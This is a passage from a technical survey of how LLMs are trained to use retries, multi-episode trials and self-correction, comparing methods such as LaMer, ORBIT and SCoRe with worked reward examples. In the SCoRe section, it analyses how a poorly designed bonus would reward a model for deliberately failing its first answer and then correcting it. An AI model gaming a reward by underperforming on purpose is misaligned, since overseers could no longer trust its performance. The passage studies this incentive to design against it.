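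Other methods delete old material without summarizing it. *Beyond Turn Limits* (2025) removes older search results but keeps the agent's own reasoning, which allows up to 100 turns in a context of 32,000 tokens. *GLM-5* reports that keeping only the five most recent tool results raised its model's score on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, from 55.3% to 62.0%. This suggests that some forgetting can help, but the comparison used a finished model, so it doesn't show how deletion affects training. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixed strategy that summarizes the context when it exceeds 80,000 tokens and in some cases discards it and restarts the model's work. Discarding everything fully resets the agent's memory in the middle of an episode. If the agent has been editing code, it then finds its own changes in the sandbox with no record of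 why it made them.

### Notes that outlast an episode

Resetting the environment deletes any notes in the sandbox, so a developer who wants to keep them has to copy them into the next sandbox or put them in the next context. The task then starts over, but the agent's memory is only partly reset because the notes carry over.

Jiang and colleagues carry memory between episodes with written reflections. If an episode fails, the model writes down what went wrong and what to try next, and a new episode begins from the same starting state. By default, the context also includes the full record of the earlier episodes, so the memory doesn't reset until the trial is over. The developer can shorten this record to save space, and could keep only the reflections.

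The reward also has to extend past the end of the episode. Jiang and colleagues train each reflection on the reward of the next episode. They also give every action credit for later episodes, weighted by 0.6 for the next episode and 0.36 for the one after. If a developer kept the notes but scored each episode separately, the model could learn to use them but would get no reward for exploring or for writing notes that help the next episode.

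## When retries inside one episode amount to a trial

Suppose a coding agent submits a program, sees a test fail and submits another program, with everything still in its context. A developer could call this one episode with several attempts or a trial with several episodes. Anyone can rewrite a trial as a single episode, so whether the retries amount to a trial depends on which features of a trial they keep, not on what the developer calls them.

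### A trial rewritten as one episode

Beck and colleagues rewrite a trial as one episode of a partially observable environment, meaning one whose full state the agent can't see. The full state at step *t* is the pair (*M*, *s*ₜ). *M* is the task instance, including its rules and rewards, and stays fixed throughout the trial. *s*ₜ is the ordinary state within that task, such as the agent's position in a maze. The agent observes *s*ₜ, its last action and its last reward, but never *M*. A reset becomes an ordinary transition, and this episode contains all the rewards of the trial.

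Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, express this as a rule in which the agent goes back to a starting state the first *K* − 1 times it is about to reach the end state, and the episode ends only on the *K*th time. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) describes all interaction with a task instance as one episode and covers the multi-episode case by adding a reset every *T* steps.

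In such an environment, the best policy needs only the current state and a belief about *M*, meaning a probability for each possible task instance given everything the agent has seen. In the earlier example of the sure reward and the four boxes, the belief after one empty box is 1/3 for each of the other three. Alver and Precup tested whether the hidden state of an RL² network holds such a belief. They trained a second agent whose memory was cleared after every episode, but which saw a label identifying the task instance from the second episode onwards. If the hidden state carries only a belief about the task instance, the label should be an adequate substitute for it.

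One test was a bandit with two levers, only one of which ever gave a reward, and ten pulls per trial. Both agents averaged 9.5, the expected score from guessing once and then choosing correctly nine times. The other test was a corridor with a goal at its left or right end. Both agents searched for the goal in the first episode and walked straight to it in the second. The label did replace the memory, but each test had only two task instances. The agents also had no reason to give up reward for information, since guessing a lever and searching for the goal were already the best ways to earn reward in the first episode. The experiment therefore supports a claim about what the memory contains, but provides little evidence about how an agent learns to give up reward to explore.

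Rewriting a trial as one long episode also leaves open which rewards count. *Estimating Disentangled Belief about Hidden State and Hidden Task for Meta-RL* (2021) describes one long episode made of *N* shorter episodes, and allows the evaluation to cover either all *N* or only the last. Both versions have the same resets and memory, but they reward different behaviour in the early episodes, so the term "one episode" doesn't specify how much exploration is rewarded.

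### Six properties to check

A trial of the kind used in RL² has six properties that matter here:

- Every episode poses the same task instance.
- The agent remembers the earlier episodes.
- It gets informative feedback after each one.
- The environment returns to a starting state after a failure.
- Earlier actions get credit for rewards in later episodes.
- A success pays again each time the agent repeats it.

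Retries inside one episode usually have two features of a multi-episode trial. The prompt doesn't change, and the earlier attempts stay in context unless a summary replaces them.

A model that retries within one episode may not learn whether it has succeeded. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write programs over several turns. After each program, the model sees one failing test from a public set, but it never sees its reward, which is the share of hidden tests the program passes. Once the program passes all the public tests, the model is told so and prompted to check for cases the hidden tests might cover. At that point it doesn't know whether it has succeeded, although it would in a trial that reports the reward.

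Alver and Precup found earlier that RL² performs poorly when rewards are sparse, and they attribute this to weak feedback. They argue that without an immediate reward the agent can't update its belief about the task. This is a little too strong, because an empty box gives no reward but still rules out one of the four possibilities. The agent needs to observe an outcome that differs between task instances.

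Whether the environment needs restoring before a retry depends on the task. When each attempt is a complete program, the new one replaces the old, so a failed attempt leaves nothing to repair. The experiments of Jiang and colleagues include Minesweeper, where opening a mine ends the game, and Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. In Sokoban, a box in a corner may stay there for good, and a retry without a reset would then start from a lost position. Software repair falls between these cases. An agent can usually undo its own edits, but it may not be able to recover deleted data or reverse a change to an outside system.

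Earlier attempts often get credit for a later success without a separate mechanism for assigning it. If a rollout contains three attempts and gets one outcome reward, GRPO gives every token in it the same advantage. A success on the third attempt then reinforces the first two as well, including any useful test the agent ran along the way. The earlier attempts lose this credit if the developer trains each attempt on its own reward.

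Of these properties, retries most often lack the last, because an episode usually ends once the agent succeeds or gives only one reward no matter how many correct answers the agent submits.

### Three picks in one episode

The box example shows how much some of these properties matter. Suppose the agent makes its three picks within a single episode, and the winning box still refills after each pick. If all three picks count, this is equivalent to the original trial, and opening boxes is worth 1.5, compared with 0.9 for the sure reward.

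Suppose instead that only the last pick counts, as when a grader scores only the final submission. The agent opens two different boxes first. With probability 1/2 it finds the reward, and it can then pick that box again and receive a reward of 1. Otherwise two boxes remain, and it has a 1/2 chance of choosing correctly. The expected reward from exploring is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.75, compared with 0.3 from the sure reward. The first two picks don't affect the score, like the unscored episodes in E-RL². Under these conditions, one episode with a single final reward gives the agent a strong reason to explore.

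The sure 0.3 is better again if an empty box ends the episode. The agent then reaches the last pick with a known winning box only if its first box was the right one, which has a probability of 0.25. Waiting until the last pick to open a box gives the same 0.25. The sure 0.3 is also better if the agent can't see what its first two boxes contained, since its last pick is then a blind guess.

| Rules for the three picks | Opening boxes | Sure reward |
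|---|---|---|
| Every pick counts | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Every pick counts, but the winning box doesn't refill | 0.975 | 0.9 |
| Only the last pick counts | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Only the last pick counts, and the contents stay hidden | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Only the last pick counts, and an empty box ends the episode | 0.25 | 0.3 |

In the second row, the agent can collect the reward only once, then takes the sure 0.3 on any remaining picks. Exploring is still better, but its advantage shrinks from 0.6 to 0.075, because half of the 1.5 in the original trial came from returning to the winning box.

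A coding environment can contain something like the empty box that ends the episode. In *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, 2025), the model may revise its program until it passes all the public tests or runs out of turns. A grader then runs private tests. A program that passes the public tests but fails a private one therefore ends the episode with no reward and no chance to retry. Chen and colleagues let the model continue after the public tests pass, so it can still retry.

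### Trials that stop at the first success

LaMer, the method of Jiang and colleagues, has proper resets between episodes, yet its reward is easy to reproduce with in-episode retries. If *e*ₙ is the discounted return of episode *n*, counting from zero, the return of a three-episode trial is

*e*₀ + *g* *e*₁ + *g*² *e*₂,

where *g* is the discount per episode. A LaMer trial stops at the first success. A failed episode earns 0 and a success earns *R*, so no more than one of these terms can differ from zero. If *k* episodes fail and the agent then succeeds at step *t* of the next one, the whole return is

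*R* × *g*ᵏ × γᵗ,

where γ is the discount per step. Jiang and colleagues set *R* to 10 and, by default, *g* to 0.6. Leaving aside the discount per step, success in the first episode is worth 10, in the second 6 and in the third 3.6.

A developer could give these same rewards to the first, second or third attempt inside one episode. *Beyond Binary* (2026) already treats code generation as a single run of repeated attempts. The model writes up to *T* programs, each with the earlier programs and their results in context, and the process ends when a program passes the tests or the turns run out. LaMer uses the same stopping rule. The lack of a reset between attempts makes no difference here, because each attempt is a complete program. With a discount per attempt, the single episode and the multi-episode trial would reward the same behaviour.

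The discount *g* determines how much such a reward favours exploration. For example, a direct policy might solve 50% of tasks on its first attempt and 10% of the remaining tasks on each later attempt, while an exploratory policy solves 30% and then 60%. Over three attempts, the direct policy solves 59.5% of tasks and the exploratory policy 88.8%. At *g* = 0.6, again without the discount per step, their average returns are 5.46 and 6.12, so training favours the exploratory policy. When *g* is below about 0.47, training favours the direct policy. At *g* = 1, the objective is the share of tasks solved within three attempts, with earlier attempts visible to later ones.

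Jiang and colleagues' published update doesn't exactly follow this objective. The objective discounts everything in episode *n* by *g*ⁿ from the start of the trial, so the exact gradient would multiply the credit for an action in that episode by *g*ⁿ. Their formula omits this factor and measures each action's return from its own episode onwards. If the agent succeeds in the third episode, its actions there get credit based on a return of 10, while those in the first get credit based on 3.6. Implementations of policy gradients often drop discounts of this kind. Here, the omission gives late attempts the same weight in training as early ones, whenever the agent reaches them. When the algorithm credits an exploratory action, it still discounts later success by the same amount relative to success in the current episode.

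### Trials that continue after a success

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let the agent continue after it succeeds. Their method, ORBIT, gives the agent three episodes on a task instance and keeps the full transcript in context. They tell the agent in the prompt that each episode resets the environment but leaves the task the same. The reward is the number of episodes in which the agent completes the task, with no discount.

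Lin and colleagues apply GRPO to whole trials, in groups of four. Suppose the agent completes the task three times in one trial, once in another and never in the remaining two. The group average is 1, so the trials' advantages are 2, 0, −1 and −1. Every action in the first trial gets an advantage of 2, including the search that led to the first success. The algorithm scores the trial as one long rollout, so cross-episode credit doesn't need a special formula.

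If an agent always repeats a success once it has found one, ORBIT's reward is surprisingly close to LaMer's:

| First success | LaMer's return | Share of maximum | ORBIT's reward | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode 1 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Episode 2 | 6 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Episode 3 | 3.6 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.33 |

In a small puzzle that restarts from the same position, as LaMer's episodes do, the agent can copy its successful moves from the context. The stopping rule may therefore make little difference to how much it explores.

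The two rewards differ when repeating a success takes skill. ORBIT draws a new starting state for each episode while the rules stay fixed, so repeating earlier moves may not work. Its training games also include blackjack and a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent chooses moves with fixed but hidden probabilities. A win in either game may be luck. Under LaMer's rule, a lucky win would end the trial with full reward, whereas ORBIT gives more reward to an agent that works out the opponent's habits and keeps winning. To reward this kind of learning across retries, a developer would need to let the agent continue after a correct answer and reward it again, preferably on a changed version of the problem with the same hidden facts.

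### Whether ordinary tasks hide anything

Conjecture goes further than the rewriting argument and claims that almost every ordinary task is already a distribution of tasks. Its example is an agent solving one particular maze. The agent may start from a random square, and its memory may start in a random state. Because the agent chooses its actions partly at random, it can reach the same square by different routes and with different memories. A good policy has to work in all these cases. Conjecture calls the argument "somewhat pedantic" but says it blurs the boundary between meta-reinforcement learning and an agent "merely adapting during a task".

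The boundary is blurred, but these three kinds of variation don't require the agent to learn anything about the maze. If the agent can see which square it is on, training can store in its weights a fixed rule that gives the best move from each square. Beck and colleagues note that a policy based only on the current state is enough in standard reinforcement learning. If the walls or the target change from one task instance to the next, such a rule no longer works, and the agent needs its history to know where to go. So the variation has to involve a fact that the agent can't see at the start, that stays fixed across its attempts, and that affects what it should do.

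Language models train on many different tasks, but a prompt may leave nothing important hidden. A well-written programming problem states the input, the required output and the limits on running time. A failed program then reveals only the model's own error, which the model could in principle have found by checking its reasoning. Fixing a bug in an unfamiliar repository depends on more hidden information, such as the layout of the code, the installed packages and the behaviour of other parts of the program. An agent can usually discover these by reading files and running commands before it submits anything, so it can adapt within one attempt.

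Retries can reward exploration even when the prompt specifies everything, which is a good objection to drawing the line here. A model that has thought of four programs and can't tell which is right is in much the same position as the agent facing four boxes. A failing test eliminates one candidate, and the model can use that in its next attempt. Sokoban offers some evidence for this objection, because its board is fully visible and Jiang and colleagues still found that training on trials helped.

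A model can reduce its uncertainty about its own reasoning by thinking longer or training more, but it can't work out which closed box is full just by thinking. As a model improves at fully specified problems, it should have less reason to use early attempts as experiments, but it will still have that reason on tasks with hidden facts, however capable it becomes. Training on retries over programming problems might therefore teach a model to recover from its mistakes without teaching it much about investigating an unfamiliar environment.

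### When credit for later attempts is unnecessary

Jain and colleagues argue that for code generation, a developer can do without credit from later attempts altogether. They call the relevant condition one-step recoverability, and define it through the advantage function of an optimal policy:

*A*\*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) − *V*\*(*s*).

*V*\*(*s*) is the expected return from acting optimally in state *s*. *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return from first taking action *a* and acting optimally afterwards. The difference *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) − *V*\*(*s*) is zero for a best action and negative for a mistake, and its size is how much the mistake lowers the expected return.

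The published definition requires *A*\* to be at most 1, which is true of every problem because *A*\* is never above 0. Chen and colleagues give the more useful version, −1 ≤ *A*\* ≤ 0. With rewards between 0 and 1, this means no single mistake loses more than the full reward for one attempt.

Jain and colleagues argue that code generation meets the condition because whether a program is correct depends only on the problem, not on the programs that came before it. They therefore set *Q*\* equal to the reward of the current program and *V*\* equal to the reward of the best possible program. A wrong program falls short of the best by 1, and a correct one by 0. If there is another turn, the loss from a wrong program is smaller, because an optimal policy would write the correct one next and lose only a little to the discount.

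On this basis, Jain and colleagues train a model to imitate good programs. For each problem, a second network scores all the programs collected so far, and the model is trained to produce the highest-scoring one at every turn, whatever it had tried before. They prove that the resulting loss grows at most linearly with the number of turns *T*. Without recoverability, it can grow with *T*², because one early error can leave an imitator in unfamiliar situations where it makes errors on all the remaining turns.

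However, the bound on mistakes doesn't by itself justify ignoring later rewards, as the original box example shows. An agent that takes the sure reward first gets 0.3 and can still earn 0.75 by opening boxes in the remaining two episodes, for a total of 1.05. The optimal policy earns 1.5, so the mistake lowers the total by 0.45. No other mistake in the trial lowers it by more than 1, so the trial satisfies −1 ≤ *A*\* ≤ 0. Yet an agent that maximizes each episode's reward separately makes this kind of mistake from the start and ends with 0.9.

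Jain and colleagues also state a second condition, that the optimal action must not depend on the history. Programming meets this condition because the right program for a fully specified problem is the same whatever the model has already tried, but the boxes do not, because the right box depends on which boxes were empty. Software repair can violate both conditions, since the best next command depends on what earlier commands revealed and a destructive command can rule out every later success.

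Even for fully specified programming problems, the argument concerns an optimal policy, which would write a correct program on the first turn and never need feedback. Real models need feedback, and some failed programs may lead to more helpful test results than others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this gap between the definition and real models, and try to narrow it by keeping only records of earlier attempts in which the model wrote at least one correct program. Such a record shows that the model could solve the problem at some point, but not that it could solve it on the next turn from any point in the record.

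In Chen and colleagues' training method, a fixed reference model first makes up to three attempts at each problem. The model being trained then sees these records cut off at different turns, writes only the next program, and is rewarded for that program alone. It can learn to use the failed attempts in its context, but it gets no reward for writing a first program that produces useful feedback, because the reference model wrote the earlier programs.

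They prove that the difference between this objective and one based on the model's own attempts is at most proportional to *T*√η, where η limits how far the model's probabilities may move from those of the reference model. In their experiments, models trained this way did at least as well as models trained on complete multi-turn rollouts, so the missing credit may matter little for problems of this kind. But the guarantee is strong only when η is small. If the reference model doesn't explore, a model that learned to explore would have to move away from it, which would weaken the guarantee.

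## Training models to answer again after a wrong answer

Question answering is the simplest setting for in-episode retries. A model answers a maths problem, then answers it again with its first solution still in context. No environment needs restoring. The prompt usually states the whole problem, so the only new information the model can receive between attempts is whether its first answer was right, and some training methods don't provide this feedback.

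Telling a model only that its answer is wrong gives it a reason to change that answer. Suppose a model has three candidate answers, A, B and C, with chances of 60%, 30% and 10% of being right. If it answers A and gets no feedback, its best second answer is still A, unless checking its work changes those chances. If it learns that A is wrong, the chance that B is right rises to 0.3/0.4 = 75%, and B becomes its best answer.

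### Why the second attempt collapses

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) studied second attempts without feedback. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash competition problems from the MATH dataset. After the first solution, they told the model that there might be an error and asked it to correct any error and rewrite the solution, using the same wording whether the solution was right or wrong. A checker scored both attempts during training, but the model was never given the scores.

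Before training, asking the model for a second attempt lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%, because it corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems but changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

Kumar and colleagues first tried plain reinforcement learning, directly training only the second attempt. Both attempts improved together, the gap between them stayed the same, and the model soon stopped changing its answers. The researchers had expected the gap to widen because the first attempt was not trained directly.

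The model can earn the same reward on the training problems by learning to find and fix its mistakes or by learning to give the best possible first answer and then copy it. Since the same network writes both attempts, anything it learns about solving problems in the second attempt also helps it in the first. The model's initial behaviour probably favours copying too. Before training, it changes more than three right answers to wrong ones for every wrong answer it fixes, so early in training it usually earns more by leaving its answer alone. Once it rarely changes an answer, training has few successful corrections to reinforce. Kumar and colleagues compare this to a known meta-learning failure in which a network memorizes the training tasks and ignores the examples it should be adapting to.

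Imitating corrections also did little to improve the model's second answers. After training on pairs of wrong and right solutions, the model scored only 1.8 points higher on its second attempt than on its first. When the training data also included pairs in which both solutions were right, to discourage needless changes, the model scored 55.0% on both attempts and neither corrected a wrong answer nor spoiled a right one. As imitation training continued, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of old mistakes but worse at correcting the ones it now made itself.

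### Two stages and a bonus

SCoRe, the method that Kumar and colleagues developed in response, has two stages. In the first, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a strong penalty keeps the model's first attempts close to those of the base model. The first attempts therefore still contain the old mistakes, and the model can raise its reward only by improving its second attempt. This breaks the habit of copying the first attempt, but it doesn't guarantee that the model learns to correct it, because the model could also ignore it and write a better solution from scratch.

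*MM-ReCoder* (2026), a later method for writing code that reproduces a chart, separates the attempts differently. In the first stage, the model writes several second attempts from one shared first attempt, so a second attempt can score above the group's average only by being a better revision. The second stage trains both attempts together, as in SCoRe.

In SCoRe's second stage, each attempt earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are these two rewards, the second attempt also earns a bonus of

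α(*r*₂ − *r*₁),

with α set to 10. Leaving aside a small penalty for moving away from the base model, the four possible outcomes earn these rewards:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for the first | Bonus | Reward for the second, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | right | 0 | +10 | 11 |
| right | wrong | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| right | right | 1 | 0 | 1 |

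A wrong answer followed by a correction earns a total reward of 11 over both attempts, while two right answers earn only 2. A model trained on that total would get the most reward by failing on purpose and then correcting itself. SCoRe avoids this by crediting each attempt only with its own reward, which amounts to a discount factor γ of 0 between attempts. If the first attempt were also credited with the second attempt's reward, discounted by γ, a deliberate failure followed by a certain correction would earn 11γ, and two right answers would earn 1 + γ. Failing on purpose would then earn more reward for any γ above 0.1.

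This choice also removes the counterpart of cross-episode credit, so SCoRe never rewards a first attempt for making the second one easier. Kumar and colleagues tried including that credit, with γ = 0.8 and a smaller bonus, α = 1. At those values, the first attempt earns 1.6 if it is wrong and the second is right, and 1.8 if both are right. The reward therefore didn't favor failing on purpose, but the model still stopped correcting itself. Crediting the first attempt for the second one's reward wasn't enough to prevent the collapse.

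With the bonus, a correct second attempt earns 11 more than a wrong one, whether the first attempt was right or wrong, because the second attempt can't change *r*₁. On average, the update is the same as if the second attempt's correctness counted 11 times. Subtracting 10*r*₁ mainly reduces noise, because individual rewards are then large only when the answer changes from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

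### What SCoRe gained

On 500 held-out MATH problems, SCoRe reached 60.0% on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. Kumar and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| First attempt only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| SCoRe without its first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
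| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |

Both parts appear to help, although a difference of two points is only ten problems. SCoRe improved the change in accuracy between attempts on mathematics problems by 15.6 points over the base model, which is the paper's headline result. Most of that gain, 14.4 points, came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. It did so on 1.4% of problems, down from 15.8%. The share of problems it corrected rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

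The benefit is even smaller when compared with ordinary training. A model trained only on first attempts got 61.8% right on its first attempt. SCoRe's second attempt scored 2.6 points higher, but the model had to generate roughly twice as much text.

SCoRe worked better on programming. After training, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 52.4% of the short programming problems in HumanEval on its first attempt and 64.6% on its second, without seeing any test results. On the second attempt it fixed 15.2% of the programs, about twice as many as before training, and broke 3.0%. The reason for the better result is unclear. Models may notice mistakes more easily in programs than in calculations, but the experiments also used different models.

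Second attempts also helped when combined with voting. With 32 solutions per problem, taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points when all were first attempts and by 10.5 points when half were corrections. But SCoRe trained the model on only two attempts, and when Kumar and colleagues asked for ten, accuracy rose slightly after the second and then levelled off.

### Self-correction in newer models

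Asking for a correction made Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers worse, but *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports that a prompt alone now improves the answers of most models it covers. Averaged over its benchmarks, the relative gain was 27% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 47% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. A stronger Gemini Pro model gained less, perhaps because it already corrects itself while working on its first answer. Most of SCoRe's improvement on mathematics came from preventing corrections from making answers worse, so it may help current models less.

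Long reasoning also makes SCoRe harder to use, because the context has to hold the whole first attempt as well as the second. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) applied SCoRe to Qwen3 reasoning models and compared it with Reflexion, which prompts a model to reflect on a failure and try again. The two methods solved about the same share of problems at least once, but SCoRe had lower average accuracy because its second attempts often ran out of context.

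Reinforcement learning also does not produce self-correction in a model that can't do the underlying reasoning. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested this in Korean. After ordinary training with GRPO, models received wrong solutions to 100 problems from each of two maths collections and had to find and correct the errors. This training alone produced neither self-correction nor better reasoning in Korean.

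### A bare "wrong"

Telling the model that its answer is wrong removes the main cause of the collapse. In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B, on 8,000 maths questions. For each question, they picked a random limit of one to five attempts and stated it in the prompt. After a wrong answer, they told the model that it was wrong and how many attempts remained. The rollout ended at the first right answer or when the attempts ran out.

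The reward was +1 for a right answer in any attempt, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and −1 otherwise. A success on the fifth attempt therefore counted as much as one on the first. The training algorithm used no discount, so earlier attempts could get full credit for a later success. The training needed no special stages or bonuses. Chung and colleagues attribute this to the feedback, since a model told that its answer was wrong gains nothing by repeating it, whereas SCoRe's model has a strong incentive to copy its first answer.

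A model trained to answer again after a wrong answer averaged 45.6% accuracy on five maths benchmarks with one attempt and 52.5% with two. A control model with the same training on single attempts improved only from 42.3% to 43.2%. The second attempt thus corrected about 13% of the first model's wrong answers and less than 2% of the control's. With two further attempts, the first model reached only 53.8%.

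These gains aren't directly comparable with SCoRe's, because here a second attempt follows only a wrong answer, so it can't replace a right answer with a wrong one. The control also had its failed answer in context, so the experiment doesn't show how two independent attempts would have done. The advantage on first attempts is uncertain, since the multi-attempt model was better on some benchmarks and worse on others. Its largest relative lead was on AIME 2024, where it scored 20.0% against 13.3%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

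### Models that repeat the same wrong answer

The control's poor second attempts fit a pattern found in several models after reinforcement learning on single attempts (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*). Liu, Wang and colleagues call an answer effective if the model hasn't already given it to the same question. The series A, A, B, A, B has two effective answers out of five, a ratio of 40%.

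Liu and colleagues compared published models before and after such training. The ratio fell from 78.0% to 65.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and from 38.0% to 15.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO, another variant. Five identical answers would still score 20%, so the 15.4% must come from a longer series or a stricter count. The ratio changed less for other models, falling from 57.6% to 51.7% for one with 7 billion parameters. A model that Liu and colleagues trained themselves gave the same wrong answer every time on about 70% of the questions it failed five times in a row.

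Part of the explanation is that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. If a model gives each answer *y* with probability *q*(*y*) and ignores what it has said before, two of its answers agree with probability

Σ *q*(*y*)².

The chance that two independent samples give the same answer is 0.5 when two answers are equally likely, and 0.82 when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. A model that has become more certain will therefore repeat itself more. On most questions that certainty may be justified, so more repetition is not always a sign of worse reasoning. Repeating an answer is a fault when the model has been told that the answer is wrong.

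Liu and colleagues also calculate what a model can gain by avoiding its failed answers. In the earlier example of four closed boxes, three independent guesses find the full box with probability 1 − (3/4)³ = 0.58, while three guesses at different boxes find it with probability 0.75. The best possible policy that sees earlier attempts always does at least as well as the best one that doesn't, because it can ignore them. However, the results on single-attempt training show that a model may see its failures and still not use them.

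Their remedy is close to the method of Chung and colleagues. The model gets up to five attempts in training, and after each wrong answer it reads a short message such as "Try Again". The rollout ends when it succeeds. They add two terms to the reward:

- **A discount for late success.** A right answer on attempt *t* earns 0.5ᵗ in the main version, which is 0.5 on the first attempt, 0.25 on the second and 0.125 on the third. Compared with a constant reward, this reduced the number of attempts by about 10% without lowering the success rate.
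- **A penalty for repetition.** The model loses λ(1 − *E*/*T*), where *E* is the number of effective answers, *T* is the number of attempts and λ sets the size of the penalty. Five identical answers cost 0.8λ and five different ones cost nothing.

During training, the share of effective answers rose from 80% to over 90%. On held-out maths problems, success within five attempts was 5.5 to 10.9 points higher than after single-attempt training, across five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in the main experiments, it rose from 79.7% to 88.5%. When allowed only one attempt, models trained either way did about equally well.

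The gains often carried over to other subjects, but some of them need an explanation other than better reasoning. Questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, have four possible answers. Five independent blind guesses would find the right answer to 76% of them, and trying each option in turn would find it every time. After single-attempt training on mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 66.8%, worse than five blind guesses. With "Try Again" training it scored 85.2%. Much of that improvement could come from learning not to repeat failed answers.

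Liu and colleagues also compared the message with a blank prompt and found that the message raised peak performance by more than 8%. The blank prompt carries nearly the same information, because the model gets another attempt only after a wrong answer. The message may have helped by making that information easier for the model to use.

### Rewarding progress inside one chain of thought

A reasoning model may try several approaches before it answers. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) treat this as a meta-reinforcement learning problem. They divide a chain of thought wherever the model writes a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", and call each stretch an episode. In this report's terms, these stretches are parts of a single attempt, because nothing resets and no feedback arrives between them.

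To measure whether the stretches help, they interrupt the model after each one and make it answer at once. Let *J*ⱼ be its chance of being right when interrupted after stretch *j*, and *J*\*ⱼ the chance for the best possible model with the same budget. The cumulative regret over *k* stretches is the expected value of

Σ (*J*\*ⱼ − *J*ⱼ), with *j* running from 0 to *k* − 1.

Suppose the best possible model is always right. One chain of thought has a 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8 chance of success after its four stretches, and another has a 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 chance. Adding up how far each chance falls short of 1 gives regrets of 1.7 and 2.6. An outcome reward gives both chains the same expected reward because they end with the same chance of success, even though the second made no progress in its second and third stretches.

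Qu and colleagues applied this kind of test to a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In solutions with 6 to 10 stretches, accuracy rose with each stretch. In solutions with 41 to 45, further stretches often didn't help and sometimes made the answer worse. Stopping the model earlier and taking the most common of several sampled answers worked better, so the model already had enough information to do better but wasn't using it.

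Their training method, meta reinforcement fine-tuning, adds a reward for progress, defined as the change in *J* from one stretch to the next. A stretch can earn this reward without containing a better answer. In the box example, opening an empty box raises the chance of guessing correctly next time from 1/4 to 1/3, so it would immediately earn 1/12. SCoRe's bonus is zero when one wrong answer follows another, however much the second attempt narrowed the possibilities.

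Adding up progress over a whole chain would give 0.6 for both of the chains above, so training has to compare them partway through. The reinforcement learning version cuts a chain of thought at a random point and samples some continuations that answer immediately and others that keep thinking. Scoring them as one group makes further thinking more likely only where it does better than stopping.

Accuracy improved slightly. On five maths benchmarks, one model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 54.5% to 55.9%, compared with 55.0% after training on outcome rewards alone. Another rose from 44.9% to 47.1%, compared with 46.0%. Qu and colleagues correctly describe these gains as two to three times those from ordinary training, but the difference is only about one percentage point. The reduction in text was more substantial. On AIME 2024, the second model matched its earlier accuracy with about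 a fifth of the tokens. A simple penalty on length, tested on the first model, lowered its accuracy by 3.7 points. Measuring progress also requires extra sampling during training, and Qu and colleagues leave open how the methods would compare with equal computing power.

### What a second attempt teaches

When the only feedback is "wrong", retries give a model little reason to explore. Suppose again that answers A, B and C have chances of 60%, 30% and 10% of being correct, and that the model gets two attempts. Trying A and B in either order succeeds with probability 0.9, and any pair that includes C does worse. The model therefore loses nothing by giving its most likely answer first, and if a later success earns less, that order is strictly better. Chung and colleagues expect a model with many attempts left to explore more freely in the early ones. Under their reward, it can do so without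 reducing its expected reward, but exploring has no benefit as long as a failed answer rules out only itself.

This is a simplification, because a real model doesn't hold a fixed list of candidates. A failed attempt at B can do more than rule out B, since working through it may reveal a step that also settles A. Chung and colleagues' reward can credit a first attempt for this kind of help, but SCoRe's cannot. None of these experiments measures how often such help occurs.

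Without outside information, a second attempt can train a model's judgement about its own work, but SCoRe seems to train little of it. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) retrained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, with SCoRe. Average first-answer accuracy over nine benchmarks rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma. They then gave the models sound and unsound arguments against their answers, and separated the effect of better first answers from the effect of any change in how well the models decided when to revise them. The second effect was −1.3 points for Qwen and +0.2 for Gemma, so SCoRe had not improved these decisions. Training with a plain second attempt, which rewarded the final answer and penalised abandoning a right one, did no better.

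SCoRe trains a model to reread its solution and never shows it a counter-argument, so this isn't a direct replication. The runs were also short, at 250 and 100 training steps, compared with 3,000 in Kumar and colleagues' experiments on mathematics. The result shows that what SCoRe teaches doesn't extend to judging objections, but it doesn't show whether SCoRe works as intended on its own task.

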